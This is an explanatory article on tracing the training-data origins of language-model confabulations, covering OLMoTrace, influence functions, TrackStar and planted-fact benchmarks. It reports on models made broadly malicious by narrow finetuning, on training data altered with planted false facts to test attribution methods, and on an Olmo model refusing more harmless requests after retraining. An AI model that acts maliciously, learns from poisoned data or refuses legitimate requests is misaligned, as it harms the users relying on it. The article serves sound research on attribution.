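OLMoTrace has helped explain at least one confabulation. In a response to a user, OLMo 2 13B gave August 2023 as the date of its last update, although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. When Ai2 ran OLMoTrace on the response, it highlighted the words around the date and listed post-training examples that contained them. Ai2 concluded that the model may have learned the date from those examples, and removed content with such dates from the post-training data of the 32B model.

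Ai2 already knew from its data records that the date was false. The search identified a likely origin for the date and suggested what to change. It also gives a reason to distrust the model's answer. Whoever wrote the examples was evidently not describing this model's pretraining data, so the examples would have contained August 2023 no matter when those data ended.

This explanation is more convincing than most text matches would be. Pretraining is probably not the source, because web pages collected by December 2022 are unlikely to give August 2023 as the date of a last update. Post-training also teaches a model to answer questions about itself as an assistant.

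Still, nobody showed that the model would have given a different answer without those examples. A developer could test this by post-training three copies of the 13B base model, one with the original examples, one with the same examples without any cutoff dates, and one with "August 2023" changed to "May 2019", and then asking each copy the same questions many times. If the third copy answered "May 2019", that would show the date came from the examples.

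Cleaning the 32B model's data was not a test of this kind, because the two models differ in size and in other parts of their post-training data. Ai2 also didn't report the 32B model's answers about its cutoff.

Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, have gone further with a different problem. They investigated why preference training had made Olmo more willing to comply with harmful requests, as Ai2 described in September 2026. They traced part of the change to pairs of answers in which the preferred one complied and the rejected one did not, then altered the data and measured the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints. Such experiments take a lot of computation with large models, which is one reason to estimate the influence of training examples by calculation instead. They take less with small models such as Olmicro, a suite that Ai2 released in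 November 2026 with checkpoints from throughout training, so researchers can restart from one of them with different data.

A critic could also have challenged the date without seeing any training data. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* describes a test that asks models what happened on particular days, with eight possible answers to each question. A model's knowledge probably ends around the date when its accuracy falls towards the 12.5% expected from guessing. This test could show that August 2023 was wrong, but not why the model gave that date.

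### Matches that mislead

Liu and colleagues warn users not to interpret the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the response or as evidence for it, but they also suggest using the tool to check facts. In their example, a model states that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and OLMoTrace finds ten documents with the same words. This use is compatible with the warning if the user opens the documents and judges how reliable their sources are. A reliable history of Seattle would be equally good evidence about the Space Needle whether or not it was in the training data.

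A document can contain a claim's words without supporting the claim. A page that corrects a myth usually repeats it first, and a quiz lists wrong answers next to the right one. The family history in the Varnholt example supports a claim about Karl's birthday, but the words that match the claim don't include his first name.

Common phrases also match by chance. In one example from *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, the words "has been involved in philanthropy" in a response about Céline Dion's charity work match a document about someone else. The developers added the BM25 ranking to push such documents down the list, but it can't help when the search has found nothing more relevant.

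That seems to have happened when Willison asked Olmo 3 for his conference biography. The model described him as a co-founder of co:here who now worked at Anthropic, and both claims were false. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about Matt Hall. None of the documents it highlighted were related to Willison, so they didn't explain either error.

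Rarer phrases make better evidence, and nonsensical ones such as "vegetative electron microscopy" are better still, because few people would write them independently. But even rare phrases recur more often than one might expect. According to Ai2, Tuhin Chakrabarty's group studied self-published books on Amazon and counted an expression as rare if it appeared in at most five Google Books volumes and nowhere in infini-gram's collection of web text. Rare expressions from existing books covered 43.2% of the text in the 100 highest-earning books with substantial AI-written text, and 37.6% in the 100 highest-earning books with no detected AI text. An investigator who finds a rare phrase in one old document should therefore ask how often such matches occur in text written without drawing on that document.

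### When the search finds nothing

A search for exact words misses a claim that the model has reworded. A training document that contains "Varnholt, b. 14.3.1821" or gives the date in German supports the model's claim but shares hardly any wording with it. OLMoTrace can also find the relevant span and then discard it, because it keeps only a few of the rarest matches, and a long response about Varnholt's career might contain rarer ones than his birthday.

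An investigator can avoid some of these problems by searching infini-gram directly for "Varnholt" near "1821". By default, the two terms can be up to 100 tokens apart. But when one of the terms is very common, infini-gram examines only a sample of the documents. A search for "birds" and "oil" together might return zero for this reason, according to its documentation. A count of zero is reliable only if the engine marks it as exact.

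Training data can give a model good grounds for a claim that no single document states, so even a perfect search can fail to find the claim. One document might say that Varnholt was born on the day a certain bridge opened, and another might give the date of the opening. A model that combined these facts correctly would give Varnholt's true date of birth, even though no document stated it.

Finding nothing does make invention somewhat more likely. Suppose OLMoTrace would show a match for 60% of copied birthdays and, by chance, for 20% of invented ones. It would then find nothing for 40% of the copied birthdays and 80% of the invented ones. An investigator who thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the probability of invention from 50% to about 67%. (These rates are invented, and the real ones would depend on how the investigator searched.)

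### Searching for outside evidence instead

Some systems described as tracing false claims search for evidence about the facts rather than for the claims' origin in training data. *HART* (Liang, 2026) presents one that takes a false passage from a model's answer, labels the type of error and the supposed mechanism behind it, and then searches a collection of documents from Wikipedia and official websites for evidence about the passage. Liang calls this last stage "causal tracing", but the system never examines the model's training data.

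In tests, HART ranked suitable evidence first for 80% of the errors made by Qwen2.5-7B and 75% of those made by Mistral-Small-24B, compared with 11% and 10% for BM25 alone. HART compares meanings as well as words, so it can match a false passage to a correction phrased differently. However, Liang assembled the collection of 34,943 documents from evidence already gathered for the errors in the dataset. HART would probably do worse on an obscure subject for which nobody had collected evidence.

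The labels for mechanisms are much less informative. HART chooses the right label out of five 83% of the time, but about 84% of the errors in the dataset have the same label, "fabrication heuristic". A program that always chose that label would do about as well. The labels used to train and test HART also came from a language model's reading of the text, with human corrections, so they don't record what happened in training.

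A system like HART could find Varnholt's 1819 baptism if the parish register were in its collection, and this would give an editor grounds to correct the model's date. The editor still wouldn't know whether the model had taken its date from Karl's entry in a family history or made it up. OLMoTrace might lead an investigator to the family history, but it couldn't find the register unless the register was in the training data.

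## Estimating which training examples caused a claim

A text search can find a family history that contains the words "born on 14 March 1821", the date a model gave as Elias Varnholt's birthday, but it can't show whether the model would have given another date without that document. To find out, an investigator needs to know the document's influence on the claim, which is how much the model's output would change if developers removed the document and trained the model again. Influence is different from support, because a document supports any claim it states or implies, whatever effect it had on the model.

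### Leaving one example out

The direct way to measure influence is to train the model twice, once with the document and once without it, and compare the results. Suppose the model gives 14 March 1821 a probability of 40% with the family history in its training data and 5% without it. The document's leave-one-out influence on that probability is then 35 percentage points.

An investigator rarely knows in advance which document to leave out. C4, a web text dataset often used for pretraining, contains 365 million English documents, so retraining without each one in turn would take 365 million more training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect of leaving out each document from a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into modern machine learning.

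### The influence function formula

The method replaces removal with something easier to calculate. It works out how fast the output would start to change if an example counted very slightly less in training, then assumes that the change continues at the same rate until the example counts for nothing. The estimated change in a quantity m when developers remove example z is

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{n}\;\nabla m(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

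- m is whatever the investigator wants to explain. It is usually the model's loss on the claim, which is high when the model finds the claim unlikely.
- n is the number of training examples, so 1/n is the weight of a single example.
- ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, which describes how strongly z pulls on each parameter. If the model already predicts z almost perfectly, z has almost no pull and almost no estimated influence.
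- H, the Hessian, describes how the average loss over all the training examples curves as the parameters θ change. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a pull into a movement. Koh and Liang compare this factor to the resistance of the other examples. The parameters move a long way in directions that hardly affect the other examples, and only a little in directions that would make the model predict them much worse.
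- ∇m(θ) describes how sensitive m is to each parameter. Multiplying by it keeps only the movement that matters for the claim.

If m is the loss on "Varnholt was born on 14 March 1821", a positive result means that removing z would make the claim less likely.

One can check the formula by hand on a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model outputs the same number θ every time, its training examples are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and its loss on an example x is ½(θ − x)². Training then gives the mean, which is 2. Without the 6, the mean would be 1, so the true effect of removing it is −1. The formula gives a slightly different answer:

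1. The gradient of the loss on the 6 is θ − x, which is 2 − 6 = −4.
2. The curvature of the average loss is 1, so its inverse is also 1.
3. The quantity of interest is the output θ itself, so its sensitivity to θ is 1.
4. The estimate is therefore ⅕ × 1 × 1 × (−4) = −0.8.

The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature from all five examples, although only four would remain after the removal. Four-fifths of the curvature is 0.8, and dividing −0.8 by 0.8 gives the correct −1. In this model the error shrinks as the data grow, and would be about one part in a million with a million examples, but the serious errors in language models have other causes.

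Koh and Liang compared the formula's predictions with the results of actual retraining on images of handwritten digits. The predicted and actual changes matched closely for logistic regression, a simple model whose loss has a single minimum. They also tested a small neural network, but they continued training from its existing parameters instead of starting again, which makes agreement easier.

### Approximations for large models

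The Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 64 billion billion entries, so the matrix is far too large to store or invert. Every method for large models therefore simplifies the Hessian and loses some information.

| Method | Treatment of curvature | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | Ignores it and compares the two gradients directly | The resistance of the other examples |
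| K-FAC | Builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller tables | Interactions between layers, and some of the pattern within each layer |
| EK-FAC | Starts from K-FAC and measures again how strong the curvature is in each direction | Interactions between layers, and any error in K-FAC's directions |
| TrackStar | Estimates it from how compressed gradients vary together | Detail lost in compression, and the size of each effect |

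Koh and Liang showed that leaving out curvature can give misleading estimates. They trained a model to tell images of 1s from images of 7s and looked for the training examples that affected its answer on a particular 7. Without curvature, every training 7 appeared to help and every 1 appeared to hurt, even though many of the harmful examples were 7s that looked unlike the test image.

K-FAC keeps much of this information and is still practical to compute. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million parameters, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with one table for the layer's inputs and another for the gradients at its outputs, each with a million entries. EK-FAC corrects the result with another pass through the training data. Grosse, Bae and colleagues used EK-FAC in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*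 (2023) on models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million. To make this possible, they left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus. They also applied the method only to pretrained models, even when the text they wanted to explain came from a model with post-training.

Computing power is less of an obstacle now. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several of these methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. But they were measuring speed, and each run covered only 512 training sequences.

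TrackStar, which Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, introduced, was an earlier attempt to search a whole corpus. It processes each gradient in four steps:

1. It divides each component by that component's usual size, so that a few parameters with large gradients don't dominate.
2. It compresses the gradient from billions of numbers to 65,536. The compression mixes the numbers at random but roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
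3. It uses an estimate of curvature to weaken components that many gradients share, including those common to all the questions. Otherwise, a question worded "X is located in the following country" tends to bring up documents with similar wording, whatever X is.
4. It rescales the result to a length of 1. A long document can have a large gradient merely because it contains many tokens.

The score for a document and a claim is the similarity of their processed gradients. An investigator has to process each document only once, though the stored gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes. The fourth step, rescaling, improves the results most. Without rescaling or the curvature estimate in step 3, only 1.5% of searches of C4 found a document supporting the fact being traced among the top ten results. Rescaling alone raised this to 39.3%, and adding the curvature estimate raised it to 51.5%.

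A rescaled score no longer estimates how much the output would change, and it can favour very short texts. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) found in *Under the Influence* that 22% of the top results for factual questions were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame rescaling, which gives a single mention of a city more weight when the text contains little else.

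### Following an example through training

The methods described so far rely mainly on the finished model, so they mostly ignore when it was trained on each example. Timing can greatly change an example's influence. Suppose the one-number model starts at 0, trains on the examples one at a time, and moves halfway towards each. If it trains on the 6 first and then the four 1s, it ends at 1.125. Without the 6, it ends at about 0.94, so the 6 shifts the result by only 0.19. If the 6 comes last, the model ends at about 3.47, so the 6 shifts the result by 2.53.

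Trajectory methods take account of this. One of the simplest, TracIn, compares the gradients of the example and the claim at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results. A more exact approach follows the example's effect through every later training step. If the model saw z at step s and training ended at step T, the estimated effect of leaving z out of step s is

$$\Delta m \approx \eta_s\,\nabla m(\theta_T)^{\top}\left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}\left(I-\eta_t H_t\right)\right]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

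Here η is the learning rate, and I leaves the parameters' displacement unchanged. Read from right to left, the formula starts with the pull of z when the model trained on it. Each factor in the square brackets describes how one later step shrinks or stretches the displacement, depending on the curvature H at that step. The leftmost factor measures how much the remaining displacement affects the claim. In the one-number model, skipping the 6 at the start causes a displacement of −3. Each of the four later steps halves it, leaving −0.19.

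Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured the errors of this approach by repeating training with individual examples left out of single steps. They found two main causes. One is that the standard formula describes a simple training rule, in which every step follows the current gradient. Most developers use a rule called AdamW, which also depends on earlier gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared how well the two formulas ranked examples by their real effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance:

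| Model and learning rate | Standard formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula did better in every setting but was still poor for Llama at the higher learning rate. This reflects the other main error, from treating each training step as a straight-line change. The error grows with larger steps and accumulates over the rest of training, so examples from early in training are the hardest to assess.

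Investigators often have only occasional checkpoints, which adds another source of error. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) estimated how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters. In the smallest model, estimates from checkpoints correlated with exact values at about 0.6 early in training and 0.95 late. The measure isn't tied to any particular claim, so it can't explain the model's claim about Varnholt's birthday. But if the family history appeared in the first days of pretraining, any estimate that relies on checkpoints is likely to be least accurate for that period.

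### When support and influence come apart

In 2024, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to compare documents that support a fact with documents that influence a model's prediction of it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4 (160 billion tokens) and chose 5,415 factual queries, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each query, they retrieved ten documents with each of TrackStar, BM25, and Gecko, a program that compares texts by meaning.

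To measure support, they then checked whether any of the ten retrieved documents stated or implied the correct answer. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved document and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They call this a tail-patch test. They ran the comparison on 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia and then on all of C4.

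| Collection | Method | Queries with a supporting text in the top ten | Average change in probability after one extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | BM25 | 77.3% | +0.41 points |
| Wikipedia sentences | Gecko | 79.4% | +0.31 points |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90 points |
| C4 | BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 points |
| C4 | Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54 points |
| C4 | TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 points |

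BM25 and Gecko were much better than TrackStar at finding documents that supported the fact, but TrackStar's documents had a larger effect on the model. Even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the text TrackStar selected from the same collection.

The tail-patch test measures the effect of training on a document again at the end of training. It doesn't measure how the model would differ if the document had never been in its training data. The test also favours TrackStar, because TrackStar uses gradients to choose documents and training steps follow gradients. Chang and colleagues used the test because it was impractical to train an 8-billion-parameter model repeatedly with documents left out.

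Even so, the documents suggest several reasons why support and influence differ. A text can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. For example, a model that has read "New York" very often is more likely to guess it when it has to name a city. Of the documents TrackStar retrieved from C4, 62% contained at least part of the correct answer's name. Other documents contained clues. For a question about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top result gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess. Sindlinger and colleagues found a similar pattern with K-FAC in a much smaller model trained on Wikipedia. About 66% of the top results for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both.

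A document can also support a fact without having much measurable influence. One possible reason is that the model learned the fact early, so it already predicts the document well and the gradient is small. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason a question about the Munich Symphony Orchestra retrieved a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra instead of a statement that Munich is in Germany. Grosse and colleagues found that influence also fell almost to zero when a sequence's key phrases came in the opposite order from those in the query.

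Some results are noise. When the model correctly answered that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, the top document for that query was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. An investigator who assumes that every highly ranked document had some hidden effect can invent an explanation for almost any result.

The gap narrowed but didn't close as models became larger and trained on more text. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on documents that state the facts.

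They also used TrackStar to find documents behind the model's wrong answers to 1,592 queries. For 28.5% of these queries, at least one of the top ten documents supported the model's answer. Many of those answers were acceptable. For instance, the model had said that Ricky Gervais worked as an actor when the expected answer was "comedian", and he is both. Far more of the documents contained only part of the answer or the question, which suggests that the model was often guessing from associations. For Varnholt, the highest-ranked documents might therefore be biographies of other engineers born in the 1820s. None would contain the false date, and deleting any one would probably change little.

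### Training that stops early

The original derivation of the influence function formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible average loss and that only one set of parameters achieves it. Neither is true of a language model. Developers stop training when they run out of time or money, and a new run from different starting parameters can produce different final parameters.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, examined why the formula often disagrees with leave-one-out retraining in neural networks. They separated the disagreement into five parts:

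1. Retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula starts from the trained ones.
2. Investigators usually add a small term to the Hessian so that they can invert it, and this term keeps the parameters close to where they are.
3. Retraining can include the effect of extra training, which has nothing to do with the missing example.
4. The formula assumes that the output changes at a constant rate.
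5. Programs solve the equations only approximately.

The first three caused most of the disagreement, and for most of the networks the last two were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead estimate fairly accurately how the existing model would change if one adjusted it to stop fitting an example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. They call this the proximal Bregman response.

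This is a good defence of the method for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less helpful to an investigator trying to debunk a birthday the model gave, who needs to establish why the model came to give that date. Suppose training on the family history early on leads a model to confuse the two Varnholt brothers, and later documents reinforce the confusion. Adjusting the finished model to stop fitting the family history might barely change the date, even though the model would never have confused the brothers without it. Grosse and colleagues likewise expect their estimates to miss large reorganisations of what a model has learned.

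*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions that don't include a single minimum, influence functions approximate the result of following an example through a long enough training run. This helps explain why influence functions often work in neural networks, which don't meet the formula's original assumptions.

### Different results from different training runs

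Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. *f-INE* (2025) reports that shuffling the data was enough to make the scores from influence functions, TracIn and another common method inconsistent. It proposes a new definition of influence that compares whole sets of possible training runs.

An investigator who retrains once without the family history therefore can't be sure that removing it caused any change in the answer. The investigator can instead train several models with the family history and several without it. If eight out of ten models trained with it give 14 March 1821, and only one out of ten trained without it does, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

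Comparing average predictions can still miss a training example's effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained small networks to fit a curve and looked for the training point that mattered most. Removing one point moved the average prediction furthest, but removing another, which moved the average only modestly, made the predictions vary much more from run to run. They recommend comparing the whole range of results, and they demonstrate ways to predict that range without retraining for every document. This could matter for confabulations because a document might make a model settle on one wrong date when it would otherwise have given a different wrong date in each run.

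Those experiments used small networks. Even ten pretraining runs of a large language model would be extremely expensive, so an investigator usually has one model and one set of scores.

### A hundred copies of the same mistake

Redundancy is a more basic problem because it affects even exact leave-one-out retraining. Suppose 100 web pages give Varnholt's birthday as 14 March 1821 and one page gives another date. For simplicity, assume the model gives each date a probability equal to its share of those pages.

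| Pages removed | Probability of 14 March 1821 |
|---|---|
| None | 99.01% |
| One of the 100 | 99.00% |
| All 100 | 0% |

Each of the 100 pages has a leave-one-out influence of about 0.01 percentage points, for a total of about 1 point, but removing them all together lowers the probability by 99 points. Judging by individual scores, a reader would conclude that none of the pages mattered, even though together they were the entire cause. Influence functions have the same weakness because they estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up the estimates for its members.

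An investigator could instead retrain the model without any of the pages that give the false date, but would have to find them all first, perhaps with a text search. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used a similar check, training 270 models with different groups of sentences removed. Each model had only 67 million parameters, and the study warns that its method would be unaffordable at a much larger scale.

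Researchers also test influence methods on random groups of training examples. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) describes a test called the linear datamodeling score. This test uses 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on a random half of the data, and measures how well the summed influence scores predict which versions will have the highest loss on a given text. A good score doesn't mean a method can detect redundant copies. If each of 100 redundant pages has an even chance of removal, the chance of removing them all is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so in practice some copies always remain.

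Behaviours can have even more diffuse causes. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, briefly trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 example answers. They then tried to remove seven behaviours, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like that. Yet removing the 10% of examples that EK-FAC or other methods ranked highest generally did no better than removing 10% at random, and removing 25% didn't help much either. The one clear exception was refusing harmful requests.

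One explanation is that the model had already learned these behaviours in earlier training and the example answers only brought them out. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, most of the behaviours still appeared. Weaknesses in the ranking methods may also be part of the explanation. In a simpler test where the harmful examples were known, EK-FAC did only slightly better than random removal. None of the seven behaviours was a factual claim, and a date that appears on one web page may well be easier to remove than a conversational habit.

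In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it wrote itself, so removing one early example can change the answers it writes later and therefore the rest of its training data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that this effect is part of the example's influence. A record of the original run doesn't include the answers the model would have written without the example. For instance, the record might show a reward for one confident guess followed by many more rewarded guesses, but not whether the first reward led to the later guesses.

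### Tracing a concept instead of an answer

Standard influence functions explain why a model gave a particular string of words. An investigator may be more interested in a general tendency, such as treating obscure people as familiar. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapt the formula for this purpose. They take a direction v in the model's activations that corresponds to a concept, and replace the loss on the answer with the strength of that concept:

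$$m(\theta) = v \cdot a(x,\theta)$$

where a(x, θ) is the model's activation at a chosen layer when it processes the text x. The rest of the influence function stays the same. The result estimates which training examples made the concept more active, whatever words the model used to express it.

Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on models that had become generally malicious after training on narrow sets of bad examples, such as dangerous medical advice. When one user asked how to get revenge, the model recommended buying a weapon and mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Standard influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", pointed to examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

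Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining reduced malicious behaviour more when the ranking came from Concept Influence than when it came from standard influence functions, on all four sets of bad examples. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make a model more malicious than training on all of them, which is good evidence that the ranking had found examples that influenced the behaviour.

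The method takes about as long as a standard influence function (1,170 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161), not counting the time to invert the Hessian. A much faster version, which measures only how strongly each training example activates the concept, took 57 seconds. It worked well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely when they didn't, as when mistakes in school mathematics had made the model malicious. This is to be expected, since the faster version measures resemblance and doesn't estimate how training on an example would change the model.

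Nobody in this study traced a false factual claim, but there is a plausible way to do it. Ferrando and colleagues found a pattern that is active when a model recognises a subject, and showed that strengthening it can lead the model to confabulate. An investigator could use that pattern as v and search for the training examples that lead the model to recognise Varnholt. This might explain why the model answered at all, but it would be much less useful for explaining why the model chose 14 March, because a single date is unlikely to have its own direction.

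### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

Deleting influential examples often has little effect. The examples may not be the real cause, or deletion may be a poor way to use them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to distinguish these explanations by studying abstention, which is declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

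For each model, Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to rank the example answers from post-training by their estimated effect on abstention. In one example ranked as harmful, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know". The training answer compared them at length, although admitting ignorance might have been more appropriate. The researchers selected 2.5% of the examples from each end of the ranking, then deleted them, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, retraining the model after each change.

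Deleting or doubling training examples had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. Rewriting their answers had much larger effects. Models abstained more often on other unanswerable questions when the new answers declined the question, and less often when they attempted a reply. Rewriting influential examples generally changed abstention more than rewriting the same number of random ones.

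Luo and colleagues applied the method to harmful requests. On one set of these requests, an Olmo 2 model's safety score rose from 0.79 to 0.88 after they rewrote the most helpful examples as refusals, but only to 0.80 after they rewrote random examples. However, the model did worse on a test for unnecessary refusals of harmless requests, where its score fell from 0.52 to 0.25. When the rewritten answers instead encouraged the model to comply, the choice of examples made little difference. The safety score fell to 0.33 with influential examples and to 0.35 with random ones.

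Using influence scores to choose which examples to rewrite is a promising way to stop a model from inventing birthdays, but it gives weaker evidence about where the inventions came from. A rewritten example teaches the model something new, so it can make the model decline more often even if the original answer had nothing to do with its guesses. Testing whether the original answer was responsible would still require removing it and checking whether the model stopped guessing, and removing these same examples had little effect.

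## Tests where the source of a claim is known

Suppose a model gives a birthday for the engineer Elias Varnholt, and an investigator uses TrackStar, a method that estimates influence from gradients, to find where the date came from. TrackStar ranks a biography of another engineer first. The ranking alone doesn't show whether the biography contributed to the date, because these methods return a top ten even for a claim that no document caused. Retraining the model without the biography would test this, but it is usually too expensive. Judging the biography by how relevant it looks would favour methods that find relevant-looking documents, whether or not those documents influenced the claim.

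To grade a tracing method, researchers need claims whose source they already know. They can train a model on invented facts or deliberate errors that it could not have learned elsewhere. They can also train a second model without the documents about a fact and check that it doesn't know the fact.

Even a planted document may not be the cause of an answer. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models that work with tables instead of text, distinguishes the recorded origin of a training example, the score an attribution method gives it, and the change in the model when researchers remove it and retrain. If someone plants a page that gives Varnholt's birthday as 14 March 1821, they know where that date is in the data. But the page may have made no difference, for instance if the model would have guessed the same date anyway. Checking whether a method finds the planted page takes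 little compute, but measuring the page's effect requires retraining the model without it.

### Planted errors and corrected answers

*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto, 2022) describes an early test of this kind. The researchers took a collection of news articles with short summaries and put false names into some of the summaries. For example, one article described England's win over Norway in the Women's World Cup, and its altered summary credited the win to China. The researchers made four such swaps, each affecting between 722 and 2,383 summaries, or at most about 1.2% of the data.

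Researchers trained BART, a small language model, on data in which some examples had been altered by swaps, and it made the same mistakes when it summarised new articles. For each swap, they chose five of these wrong summaries and used several methods to search for the altered training examples. They scored the methods by mean average precision, which is 100 if every altered example ranks above every unaltered one.

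| Method | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.77 |
| TracIn, which compares gradients at several checkpoints | 3.21 |
| BARTScore, which compares the model's internal representations | 3.91 |
| BM25, which compares words | 12.91 |
| Contrastive error attribution, the new method | 93.15 |

The standard gradient method did worse than a word search, though neither did well. One likely reason is that a wrong summary of a football match has a lot in common with every other football summary, so most of the training examples that make the wrong summary more likely have nothing to do with the false name.

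The new method instead looks for examples that make the wrong summary more likely than a corrected one:

1. The researchers correct each wrong summary by changing only the false name.
2. They train one copy of the model for a few steps on the wrong summaries, and another copy for the same number of steps on the corrected ones.
3. They measure both copies' loss on every training example. If the copy that learned the corrections has the higher loss, the example probably encouraged the error.
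4. They train a classifier on the 500 highest-scoring and 500 lowest-scoring examples, and use it to rank the whole collection.

Both copies learn equally about football, so the difference between them mostly reflects the name. On the London-Belfast swap, the full method scored 96.4, and removing the comparison lowered the score to 17.7. Adding the comparison and the classifier to TracIn raised its score from 2.1 to 86.8. TracIn's gradients evidently contained much of the necessary information, but the original scoring did not isolate it.

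An investigator using this method on Varnholt would need his real birthday, or at least a plausible candidate, to compare with the model's date of 14 March 1821. The investigator could then use the parish register to show that the model's date is wrong and to help trace where it came from.

Ladhak and colleagues also tested the method on naturally occurring errors. About 18% of the summaries from a model trained on *New York Times* articles named a person who did not appear in the article. The researchers corrected 20 of these summaries by hand, used them to find suspicious training examples, removed 50,000 and retrained the model. The error rate fell to 5.2%, compared with 14.8% when they chose the examples with BM25 and 17.9% with TracIn. Removing the roughly 23,000 examples flagged by an automatic check for unsupported names lowered the rate to 7.1%. However, the new method removed about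 twice as much data as this check, and the summaries became slightly less similar to human ones.

These are failures of faithfulness, since the model contradicted or went beyond an article it was given. The method also relies on errors coming from bad training examples. Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that it may not help when a model has learned a misleading pattern from good data. It would be even less suited to a birthday the model invented because the training data didn't include it.

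### When shared wording gives the source away

BM25 has an advantage in many of these tests because the claim and the planted document use the same words. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this advantage by taking documents that supported real facts and replacing a name in each with a related but incorrect one, such as Google for Microsoft. The altered documents were still coherent, but a search for the words of the original fact was less likely to find them.

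They then measured what share of the supporting documents each method ranked in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 30.5% | 23.6% | 31.3% |
| Similarity of the model's activations | 37.6% | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| Gradient product | 46.6% | 46.5% | 22.6% |
| Gradient similarity | 49.3% | 58.4% | 62.6% |
| EK-FAC | 46.5% | 48.5% | too expensive |

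Gradient similarity, which rescales gradients so that their length doesn't matter, found many more of the documents than BM25 for all three models. But on the largest model it did no better than comparing activations, which measures resemblance and doesn't estimate influence. The gradient product, which doesn't rescale, did worse than BM25. So the test removes much of BM25's advantage, but it doesn't show that an investigator needs gradients. Jiao and colleagues also retrained models without the highest-ranked documents, and found that attribution methods could identify the documents whose removal changed the models' factual answers most.

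These percentages understate how well BM25 finds a single supporting document. Its mean reciprocal rank on the largest model was 0.83, where the score would be 1 if a supporting document always came first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked one always came second. A word search may therefore be enough to find one page with Varnholt's false birthday, but someone using it to delete every page that taught the model the date would miss most of them.

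BM25 has performed differently in other tests. According to Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, the disagreements are hard to explain because the tests differ in several ways at once. They built a test in which they could change one feature at a time. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a function with a made-up name always returns the same value. They varied the number of training documents for each fact and added distractors, which were documents worded like the test questions but about an irrelevant function.

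TRAK, a method that uses compressed gradients, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one document per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% with the same change. Distractors reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented function names were distinctive. Varnholt's surname would help an investigator in the same way, but a common name like John Smith would not.

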